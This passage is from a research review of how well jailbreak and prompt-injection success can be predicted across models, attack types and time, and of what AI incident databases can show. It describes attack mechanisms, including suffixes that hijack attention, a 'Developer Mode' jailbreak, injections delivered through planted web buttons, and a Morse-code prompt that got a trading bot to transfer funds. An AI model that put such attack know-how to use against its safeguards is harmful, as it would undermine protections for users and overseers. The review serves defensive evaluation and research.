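Research on the related task of detecting harmful requests suggests another reason why probes fail on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used in training, but caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a dataset they hadn't encountered.

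To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers paraphrased harmless versions from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%. A simple program that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets. The probes had apparently learned much more about how people phrase the requests in a particular dataset than about harm.

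Better training can fix some of this. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe on Qwen3-8B stopped 94% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded in applications it had been trained on, but only 73% in new ones. A redesigned probe stopped 95% in the familiar applications and 94% in the new ones. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one of six types of prompt injection also recognised the other five. However, these attacks probably had much in common, and none adapted to the probe.

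Adaptive attacks are much harder to detect than plain harmful requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Making a probe larger does not reliably help. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), widening a probe 16-fold raised its detection of jailbreaks from 72.2% to 78.0% on a Llama model but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo 3. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that no single design was best under every kind of distribution shift.

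### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If different attacks work in different ways, it may be better to explain them individually. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents a method for this called LOCA. It takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets the model to answer it, then looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

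LOCA changes features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable topic, such as violence or computer code. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. For every feature at every token of the jailbreak, LOCA estimates how much closer the model would come to refusing if that feature had the same strength as in the refused request. It makes the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

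On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, it took about nine. These are very small interventions compared with altering the activations at every token of a prompt, as an earlier technique did.

In one case, a jailbreak told the Llama model that it was in a "Developer Mode" and got it to answer a question about acquiring illegal firearms. LOCA restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a feature that is usually active after harmful requests and weakening one that is usually active after harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak worked partly by making the request resemble an ordinary programming task. In an earlier layer, LOCA needed five changes, and the last produced a refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless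 questions. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

LOCA explains a jailbreak only after it has worked, so it doesn't forecast anything by itself. To test whether an explanation generalises, researchers would have to find the features behind one jailbreak, use them to predict which untried prompts will succeed, and try those prompts. Kumar and Ahuja did not attempt this, and they chose local explanations because they doubted a general one would fit.

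A change that restores refusal may also have little to do with the original cause, just as brakes can stop a speeding car whatever made it speed up. LOCA copies feature strengths from tokens in the refused request, and it worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. Part of the effect may therefore come from inserting almost any material from a refused request. LOCA also uses the first token of the reply to identify refusal. In 10% of the eligible pairs for Llama, the refusal and the reply to the jailbreak began with the same word.

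Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, provide some evidence about how far such findings carry over to other prompts. They identified groups of features linked to harmful words in 265 prompts and amplified them in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The replies became more harmful across several categories of harm, especially when the amplified features were in later layers. Amplifying the same features on harmless-looking versions of the prompts had a much weaker effect. They conclude that the features are largely specific to the prompt. However, a model is less likely to write something harmful in reply to a harmless prompt, so the effect might have weakened even if the features were general.

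### Comparing internal paths

An attribution graph shows which features are active for a prompt and estimates how strongly each influences the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares the graphs of 30 attacks and 30 harmless prompts on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, to see what distinguished the attacks that worked.

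Three static measures failed to predict success: how much the two graphs differed overall, how many features the attack weakened and how many new ones it activated. Path rerouting, the researchers' term for how much an attack changed the strength of the main paths through the graph, was more promising. Its correlation with success was 0.461.

The negative results are weak too. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between the static measures and success.

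The evidence for path rerouting looked strongest in 11 attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The four that succeeded had the four highest rerouting values, which would happen only about once in 330 times if rerouting were unrelated to success. But the researchers chose the cut-off from the same data, and they included one successful attack that their sorting rule had put in another category.

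They then ran the analysis on 500 further pairs, of which 42 led to successful attacks. The rerouting measure was exactly zero for all 500, so it could not distinguish successes from failures. The two prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics, and their graphs had no paths in common. Using this measure on a new attack therefore requires finding a suitable harmless prompt to pair it with.

The researchers also tried to undo the four original successes by switching off the three features that each attack had activated most strongly. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. The researchers suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, but the features they switched off may also have had little influence on whether the model refused.

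### Mechanisms that researchers can manipulate

Experiments on larger parts of a model have been more successful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It identified heads that respond to harmful requests but become less active during successful jailbreaks. Suppressing eight of these heads in Llama 3 8B raised the rate at which the model answered plain harmful requests from 0% to 95%, while suppressing 21 randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4%.

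Other heads stayed active even when an attack succeeded, so the model's activations still carried a signal that the request was harmful. Across ten datasets, a detector that reads such signals did about as well as WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. This explanation led to a detector that works on data the researchers hadn't used to develop it.

This finding can't yet be used to predict which attacks will succeed. The comparison included only successful attacks, which for Llama 3 8B were 176 of about 10,000 attempts. To forecast success, we would need to know whether failed attacks also suppress the vulnerable heads. Yin and colleagues describe suppressing these heads as one sufficient route to a jailbreak, and real attacks may use others.

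Mehrbod and colleagues searched Llama 2 7B for the circuit that makes it start to comply with a jailbreak. A circuit is a small part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour largely on its own. They removed this circuit, about 5% of the network's connections, while the model chose its first token, then let the intact model write the rest. The model refused 80% of one set of jailbreaks and 48% of another. With a random first token added instead, it refused 30% and 28%, so disturbing the start of the reply accounts for some of the effect. Without the circuit, the model also nearly always produced the same repetitive opening, which makes it less certain that the researchers had removed a mechanism specific to jailbreaks.

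The explanation that comes closest to predicting success covers a single family of attacks. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied attacks in which a program adds a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. They generated 1,200 of these suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each designed for one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

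The researchers measured how much each suffix influenced the model's activations just before the reply, compared with the request itself. They call an unusually strong influence "hijacking". The suffixes that hijacked the activations most strongly also tended to work on the most requests. A tester could therefore use this measurement to estimate how widely a new suffix will work without having the model generate any text.

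This is a real but narrow success. Handwritten jailbreaks had much less influence on the activations than these suffixes did, so they probably work differently. The measurement is also an average over many requests and leaves considerable uncertainty about any single request.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

Even a developer who knew everything about a model's training might be unable to work out which jailbreaks it is vulnerable to. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 small models. The researchers started with 75 models, trained on 25 different collections of text with three runs per collection. Runs on the same text differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the model's initial settings and the order of the training data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model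 the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

Researchers measured how often each model answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The results for two models from the same original run had a correlation of 0.984. For models trained on the same text with different seeds, the correlation was 0.811, hardly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. Repeating one run with the same seed on other hardware produced models whose weaknesses resembled the original's barely more than those of a run with a different seed did.

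A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and much of what makes a jailbreak effective was common to all the models. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of pairs of models with different seeds, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. In some of the pairs that differed, the two top templates were probably almost equally effective.

The choice of training text mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for about half of the variation between models, although this estimate is very uncertain. A theory about training data and safety training may therefore help predict a model's general susceptibility but miss many of its specific weaknesses. Researchers have to examine the trained model itself to find those.

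### Lack of access and lack of understanding

A company with only black-box access to a model can't run any of these internal experiments. The provider could help by running them for its customers, sharing the output of a probe or publishing the weights.

Research on open models shows that even a developer with full access may be unable to explain why an attack worked. Researchers have spent years studying the Llama models, which anyone can download, yet different studies attribute jailbreaks to weakened refusal signals, suppressed attention heads, or features that make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Some of these explanations may describe the same process at different levels of detail, since suppressing certain heads could weaken the refusal signal. None of the studies combines these explanations into one that predicts success across different families of attack.

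Developers of frontier models may know more about their own systems than they have published. Most of the detailed experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the same mechanisms may not operate in the largest commercial models. However, publishing a model's weights would mainly let more people investigate its jailbreaks, and they would still have to work out why those jailbreaks succeed.

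### Predicting without explaining

Forecasters may not need to explain jailbreaks to predict them. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing how any particular fire will start. Similarly, forecasters can extrapolate failure rates from a small test, or predict a model's susceptibility to some attacks from its results on others. Zhang and colleagues also made their successful forecast about their combined multi-turn attack by comparing how existing attacks performed, without examining any activations.

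For many decisions, such as choosing between two models or setting how many people should review flagged conversations, a developer mainly needs to know how often failures will occur.

Forecasts based on past attacks become unreliable when attackers discover a new method, because the records contain no examples of it. Kirch and colleagues' probes had this problem. They predicted fairly well whether attacks using known methods would succeed, but often did no better than guessing on methods left out of their training. A correct explanation of why attacks succeed would be most valuable for new methods, because it would apply even when nobody has data on them.

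Developers also need to know why an attack succeeded to judge their repairs. Anthropic could measure how well its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique, but it couldn't tell from that measurement which other techniques exploit the same weakness. Without knowing the cause, a developer has to find and test each of those techniques separately.

An explanation of why an attack works can help attackers as well as defenders. Ben-Tov and colleagues used their findings to create suffixes that worked on up to five times as many requests, and to build a defence that cut the attack's success rate by at least half.

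## Whether predictions hold for other models, new attacks and later dates

Running thousands of attacks against every new model takes a lot of time and money. A developer can save much of both if it can predict a model's susceptibility from tests of other models. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), which compared 82 models from 24 providers.

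### Predicting susceptibility from a few replies

The method needs a collection of queries and the saved replies of models that somebody has already tested. The researchers send the new model a small random sample of the queries. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each reply into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to replies with similar meanings. The distance between models A and B is then

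*D*(A, B) = √((1/*m*) Σ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖²)

where *m* is the number of queries in the sample, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average lists for the two models' replies to query *i*, and the sum runs over all *m* queries. If the replies lie 3 units apart on one query and 4 on another, the distance is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5.

The researchers use these distances to place all the models on an eight-dimensional map, much as one could reconstruct a two-dimensional map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. They already know the attack success rates of the older models, so they can predict the new model's rate from its position relative to those models.

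The sample also gives a direct estimate, namely the share of its attacks that worked on the new model. The final forecast combines the two:

forecast = α × (success rate in the sample) + (1 − α) × (rate predicted from the map)

Trials on the older models determine the weight α, which averaged 17% when the sample contained one query and 84% when it contained 50. If 10 of 50 attacks succeed and the map predicts a rate of 40%, a weight of 84% gives a forecast of about 23%.

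Helm and colleagues tested this on the 79 models with complete replies. They repeatedly picked 50 at random as the older models, treated the other 29 as new, and tried to identify the models in the most susceptible quarter. The method used 50 of the 2,622 available queries, 98% fewer than a full test, and reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94.

A developer could use the forecast to rank the new models from most to least susceptible and then work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of the models reached so far that belong to the most susceptible quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter found so far. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25 because a quarter of the models are in the target group. A score of 0.94 means the developer would find most of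 the susceptible models with few false alarms.

The map contributed little to this score. With 50 queries, the combined forecast's average error was only 0.3 percentage points smaller than the direct estimate's. With five queries, it was 5.2 points smaller, so the map is mainly useful to people who can send a new model only a few messages. With ten queries, the combined forecast scored 0.84.

The main judge was also crude, counting any reply of at least ten characters as a success unless the reply contained one of 30 refusal phrases. It therefore measured willingness to answer more than harm. But a language-model judge, used on a subset of the replies, ranked the tested models similarly, and the method did about as well with that judge's verdicts.

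### New models, but not new attacks

Helm and colleagues tested the older and the new models on the same attacks, which they fixed in advance. Each attack was the last message of a script in MultiBreak, the collection by Song and colleagues, sent without the earlier turns. The 0.94 therefore applies to predicting how a new model will do against known single-turn attacks. It doesn't show that the same models would be the most susceptible to a technique invented next year.

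Some evidence indicates that the map captures more than models' reactions to particular attacks. A map based on one category of harm, such as adult content, predicted success rates in the other categories better than the average for all models did. A map based on queries labelled as harmless worked about as well as one based on a typical harmful category. This suggests that models differ in a general tendency to refuse, which would probably affect their response to some new attacks too. However, all the categories came from the same collection, and a new technique might work because it avoids triggering refusals.

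The experiment also did not test predictions of later models from earlier ones. The researchers split the models at random, so they often predicted a model's rate partly from models released after it. A stricter test would use only models released before a certain date to predict the rates of those released later.

The researchers also used the map to choose defences. Each defence was an example of a refused request, placed before the user's message. Borrowing the defence that worked best on the nearest model reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from another model by the same provider. With the language model as judge, the difference was less than one point. The defences also reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered, from 73% to 41% among the models for which the researchers had optimised a defence.

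### How far attacks carry over

An attack that works on one model may also work on another, which is called transfer. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for prompt injections by testing 630 combinations of task and injection on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. An injection counted as successful if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. Success rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

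Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that work on the most robust model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones, so an attacker could develop injections against the most robust model and expect them to work on the others.

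The asymmetry arises mostly because more injections worked on some models than on others. For example, 80 injections worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1. About 71 worked on both, which is 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. A model doesn't have to be robust for the injections that work on it to transfer at a high rate. Llama 4 Maverick's low attack success rate of 17% may partly reflect incompetence, because it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. Yet the injections that worked on it also worked on the other models 70% of the time on average.

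More importantly for prediction, the overlap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 is about twice what chance would produce. If success on the two models were unrelated, about 35 injections would work on both (80 × 273/630). Part of the excess comes from the format of the injections. Buttons worked far better than links on every model, and 77 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 used buttons. Assuming half of all the injections used each format, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. The rest of the excess suggests that the models share other weaknesses, though these may lie in particular tasks or websites as much as in the wording.

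Reported transfer rates are lower for many jailbreaks. In *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 13 attack methods to create prompts on four models, then tried them on three others. Average success on the new models ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method. These figures include prompts that had failed on the original model, so they aren't comparable with Korgul and colleagues' figures.

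For the same reason, an attack can succeed more often on the new model than on the original. Xu and colleagues divide the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original, and the average ratio was above 1 for three methods. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, but succeeded on the new models only 11.4% of the time. The ratio can be high simply because the attack rarely worked on the original model, so it is a poor guide to danger without the success rate on the new model.

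Sampling makes it harder to measure whether an attack transfers from one model to another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), which attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally, reports that nearly one in five prompts in its tests received both the lowest and the highest possible score over ten replies. Anyone who tries such a prompt only once on each model may conclude that it doesn't transfer, when another try might have succeeded.

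Changing an attack slightly can affect its success as much as switching models. When Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the wording in the injections for one calendar task, successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. An injection's failure on a model is therefore weak evidence that close variants will fail too.

### What an old model reveals about a new one

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a publicly available model, which means training it further on their own data. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks created on such a public model carry over best to models fine-tuned from it. A company should therefore assume that its product has inherited the public model's known weaknesses until tests show otherwise.

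Predicting the next model in a series is harder. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success tended to fall on newer models, most clearly within a family. But in Xu and colleagues' results, an attack called LLM-Adaptive succeeded 96% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, never on the later Qwen2.5-Max, and 95% of the time on the still newer Qwen3-235B. Someone who had tested only the first two would have concluded that Alibaba had fixed the problem. The three models differ in size and training as well as age, as most successive models do.

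A developer's record is still a useful starting point. In Helm and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of a developer's other models gave a reasonable first forecast for a new one. Combining the map with five queries to the new model gave a better forecast. A few queries cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to rely on the record alone.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

All these forecasts use fixed lists of attacks, whereas real attackers revise attacks that fail. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks nearly always failed against recent Anthropic models, while adaptive attacks succeeded in a minority of cases.

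A low success rate on a published list may therefore mainly mean that the developer trained the model to resist that list. Xu and colleagues considered this possibility for HarmBench, the early-2024 set of harmful requests they used. After two additional experiments, they concluded that exposure to HarmBench in training couldn't fully explain the newer models' better results. This is reassuring about the requests themselves, but attackers also change how they present requests to a model.

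When a developer uses a successful forecast to block an attack, attackers have a reason to abandon that attack, which can help make the forecast obsolete.

### Techniques that spread through user communities

Most people who jailbreak a model probably copy somebody else's method. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects such methods from online communities. Between January and May 2025 it gathered 198 distinct prompts, 43% from Discord and 31% from Reddit. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and tested the results on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models.

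Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% of the replies were neither clear refusals nor clear successes, so a different judge could have produced a very different success rate. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those from GitHub.

A rewriting method's success on one company's models was a poor guide to its success on the other's. Only 16.9% of the methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models. Elsewhere in the paper, Gasmi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of successful prompts that transferred, but it matches 12 of the 71 rewriting methods exactly.

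The number of tests is also inconsistent. Testing 198 prompts with 71 rewritings on nine models should take 126,522 tests, which the researchers miscalculate as 126,414. They report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 prompts before removing duplicates. If they tested all 312, prompts that people had posted in several places counted more than once in the results.

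Gasmi and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would be dangerous by scoring each one on its potential for harm, its sophistication and its popularity. Prompts rated as moderate risks succeeded 1.5 times as often as those rated as low risks. But they had redrawn the boundaries between the ratings after finding that the highest-scoring prompts succeeded less often than those just below them. The ratings were therefore fitted to results they already had, and nobody has shown that they predict the success of prompts collected later.

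*PrompTrend* was designed to follow prompts over time and retest them after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The researchers had not run these tests when they published, so their results don't show how quickly a technique spreads or how long it keeps working.

### Detectors that face later attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of time in *JailbreaksOverTime*, though on data from 2023. They used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. To imitate how techniques spread, they drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time they favoured those with the most votes, as a novice might, and otherwise those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They added jailbreaks from other forums, as well as 19,650 harmless messages from real chatbot users.

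The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A forecast based on the first month would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of more than 25.

Weekly retraining almost eliminated the decline. In the last month, with the alarm threshold set to flag one harmless message in 1,000, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 94.5% for the unchanged one. The retraining required no new human labels, because the detector labelled each week's messages itself and then learned from those labels. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of them.

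This success depended on having enough human labels at the start. When the researchers provided them for only the first week, the detector learned from more of its own mistakes. It then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while one that received human labels every week caught 99.8%. The task was also fairly repetitive, since 76 templates from JailbreakChat supplied 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks. Later weeks therefore contained many familiar templates with new harmful requests inserted.

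Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies. A different detector caught 51% and 79%. It checked whether the suspicious text also got a model to answer other harmful requests, rather than looking for familiar wording.

The study left out multi-turn attacks and attackers who knew about the detector, so its finding that jailbreaks change slowly may not apply to determined attackers or to the attacks people use now.

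A developer can get an overly favourable forecast even without a delay. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets and found that they scored 8.0 to 16.5 AUC points higher when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts than when they came from a dataset the detector had never encountered. Kirch and colleagues' probes had the same problem with unfamiliar attack methods. Testing on a separate dataset gives a more realistic estimate of how a detector will perform on later attacks, although those may differ even more from the training data.

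### Updates to the model, its instructions and its tools

Predictions can also fail because the developer changes the system, though some results still hold for a new version. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its tests found none in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in the later Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

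Success rates for individual requests are less stable. In *PrompTrend*, they fell from 1.9% for GPT-4 to 0.6% for GPT-4.5, but rose from 0.9% for Claude Haiku to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compared three newer Anthropic models using the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. By this measure, a company that upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have made its product easier to jailbreak.

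The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three of the five judges had to call a reply harmful, but better when one or two were enough. Fable 5 did best under every judging rule, partly because it gave no reply to 44% of the attempts.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on some tests and better on others. Attacks that relied on a single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. With the other kind of attack, the success rate on requests that endangered children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An overall rate can hide changes like these, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each type of attack and harm that matters to it.

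Changing a model's instructions can greatly change how often attacks succeed, even when its weights stay the same. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 100 different sets of instructions, and the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Their method could still identify the most susceptible quarter of these versions, with a score of 0.86 from 50 queries. So the effect of new instructions can be partly predicted, but only after querying the changed system.

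Whether a jailbreak works can depend on the date in the model's instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested jailbreaks that had repeatedly worked, changing only the date given to the model. After a single change to another plausible date, up to 32% of them failed, while the models still answered at least 97% of the harmless requests they had answered before. These results don't show that the new date made the models safer, because the experiment left out failed jailbreaks that might have worked with the new date.

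The effects of changes to an agent's tools and surroundings are harder to summarise. Korgul and colleagues presented the same 35 injections to three models as buttons and as links. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. But it made little difference whether agents received a web page as a screenshot, as code or as a simplified text description. A developer can't tell how dangerous a change is from how large it looks.

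Tests change too, which makes progress difficult to follow over several years. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points in an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, but by only 7.57 points in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The benchmark's developers warn against treating this as an improvement in safety, because they had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judges. Keeping the old test would have made the results comparable, but its attacks would have been out of date.

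The table lists the main predictions and how they fared. Several of the tests involved no passage of time.

| Prediction | What changed | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are most susceptible (Helm and colleagues) | Model | Held well for a fixed list of attacks | No time gap |
| An injection that works on GPT-5 will work on another model (Korgul and colleagues) | Model | Held 82.5% of the time on average | No time gap |
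| An unchanged detector will keep catching jailbreaks (Piet and colleagues) | Popular jailbreaks | Misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% | Nine months |
| A detector retrained weekly will keep catching jailbreaks (Piet and colleagues) | Popular jailbreaks | Held, but the detector missed most attacks of new types | Nine months |
| A model without known universal jailbreaks will have a successor without them (*AI Security Leaderboard*) | Model version | Held for Anthropic and OpenAI | One new version |
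| Fable 5.1 will resist attacks as well as Fable 5 (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*) | Model version | Failed; attack success rose from 2.72% to 8.19% | Some months |
| A jailbreak that has worked will work again (*The Date You Didn't Set*) | Date in the instructions | Failed for up to 32% of jailbreaks | No time gap |

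## What incident records can and cannot show

Most of the predictions described so far were about how often a judge would flag a model's replies. Regulators, insurers and journalists usually want to know how many incidents there are and whether the number is rising. They couldn't learn this from even a perfect forecast of attack success rates, because a lot has to happen before a weakness in a model leads to an entry in an incident database.

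### From a vulnerability to a recorded incident

A vulnerability leads to an incident only if someone finds and exploits it, the attack gets past any remaining guardrails, and the output causes harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular summary of additions to the AI Incident Database, lists a case from May 2026 in which an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The same prompt would have caused no financial loss if the bot had lacked permission to move money.

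*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to an incident database as a funnel with six stages. People have to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each stage let through half the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

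Incident databases are much more likely to include some kinds of harm than others. If an American chatbot writes something shocking and the reply spreads on social media, it will probably be recorded. If a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises everyone in certain postcodes, it probably won't be, because no single victim can see the pattern. Attacks are also hard to count because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attempts mostly go unreported.

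### What a count is made of

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share reported

This is true by definition, whatever the unit of exposure. Suppose that the use of a chatbot doubles in a year, harm per conversation falls by 30%, and the share of harms that people report rises by half, perhaps because newspapers have taken an interest:

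| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 70 | × 0.7 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,400 | × 1.4 |
| Share reported | 1% | 1.5% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 10 | 21 | × 2.1 |

Each conversation had become safer, although total harm had grown by 40%. Someone who saw only the reports might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become twice as dangerous. Which measure matters more depends on the decision. A person deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the harm per conversation, while a health service estimating how many people it will have to treat needs the total.

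Incident reports can also fall while the product gets worse, if journalists lose interest in a familiar type of failure.

### The two main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, covers alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a small group of 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by the time they wrote.

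Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 362 AIID incidents in 2025, 55% more than the 233 in 2024. This increase alone does not establish whether harm per use rose or fell, because the identity also includes the amount of use and the share of harms reported. If people reported the same share of harms in both years and the use of AI doubled, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, with the same reporting, harm per use rose by 29%. The figures for past years also keep changing as editors add older events.

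There is no full total for 2026 yet, but the editors have been adding incidents faster. They added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 between May and July 2026. These figures count what the editors processed in each period, and the second includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

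The other main source is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles, each about one event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

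This process finds far more events. AIM's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AIID's total for all of 2025. By early October 2026, AIM held about 18,100 incidents and hazards.

AIM also counts some events more than once. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a new event. Duplicates also appear within that period. In early October, AIM listed the same fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor on two consecutive days, and it had three entries for overlapping reports of cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms. Some events are also classified oddly. AIM logged a North Korean missile test as an incident, and its hazards include a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about AI.

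Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, screened AIM's entries for actual harm and merged them with the AIID and a third database. The merged dataset has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, about half the number of entries AIM alone held a month later. Much of the difference comes from leaving out hazards.

Both databases depend on news reports, so both may show more incidents simply because journalists write more about AI. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that media coverage of incidents has grown recently but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

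Totals from either source are also a poor measure of attacks on language models. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's contents, around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. Many are scams or fake pornography, in which the software did what its user wanted. Only 11 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch are in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, so attacks on language models could double in frequency without visibly changing the total.

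Individual records are more useful than the totals. One well-documented case shows that a type of harm can happen and gives developers something specific to test. The Morse code case, for example, is a good reason to check whether an agent's payment rules still hold when somebody encodes the request.

### A test against mandatory reports

To check how well press-based records reflect the incidents that actually happen, researchers need a type of incident that also has nearly complete records. Collisions involving self-driving cars in California are a rare example. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must report the cars' mileage each year.

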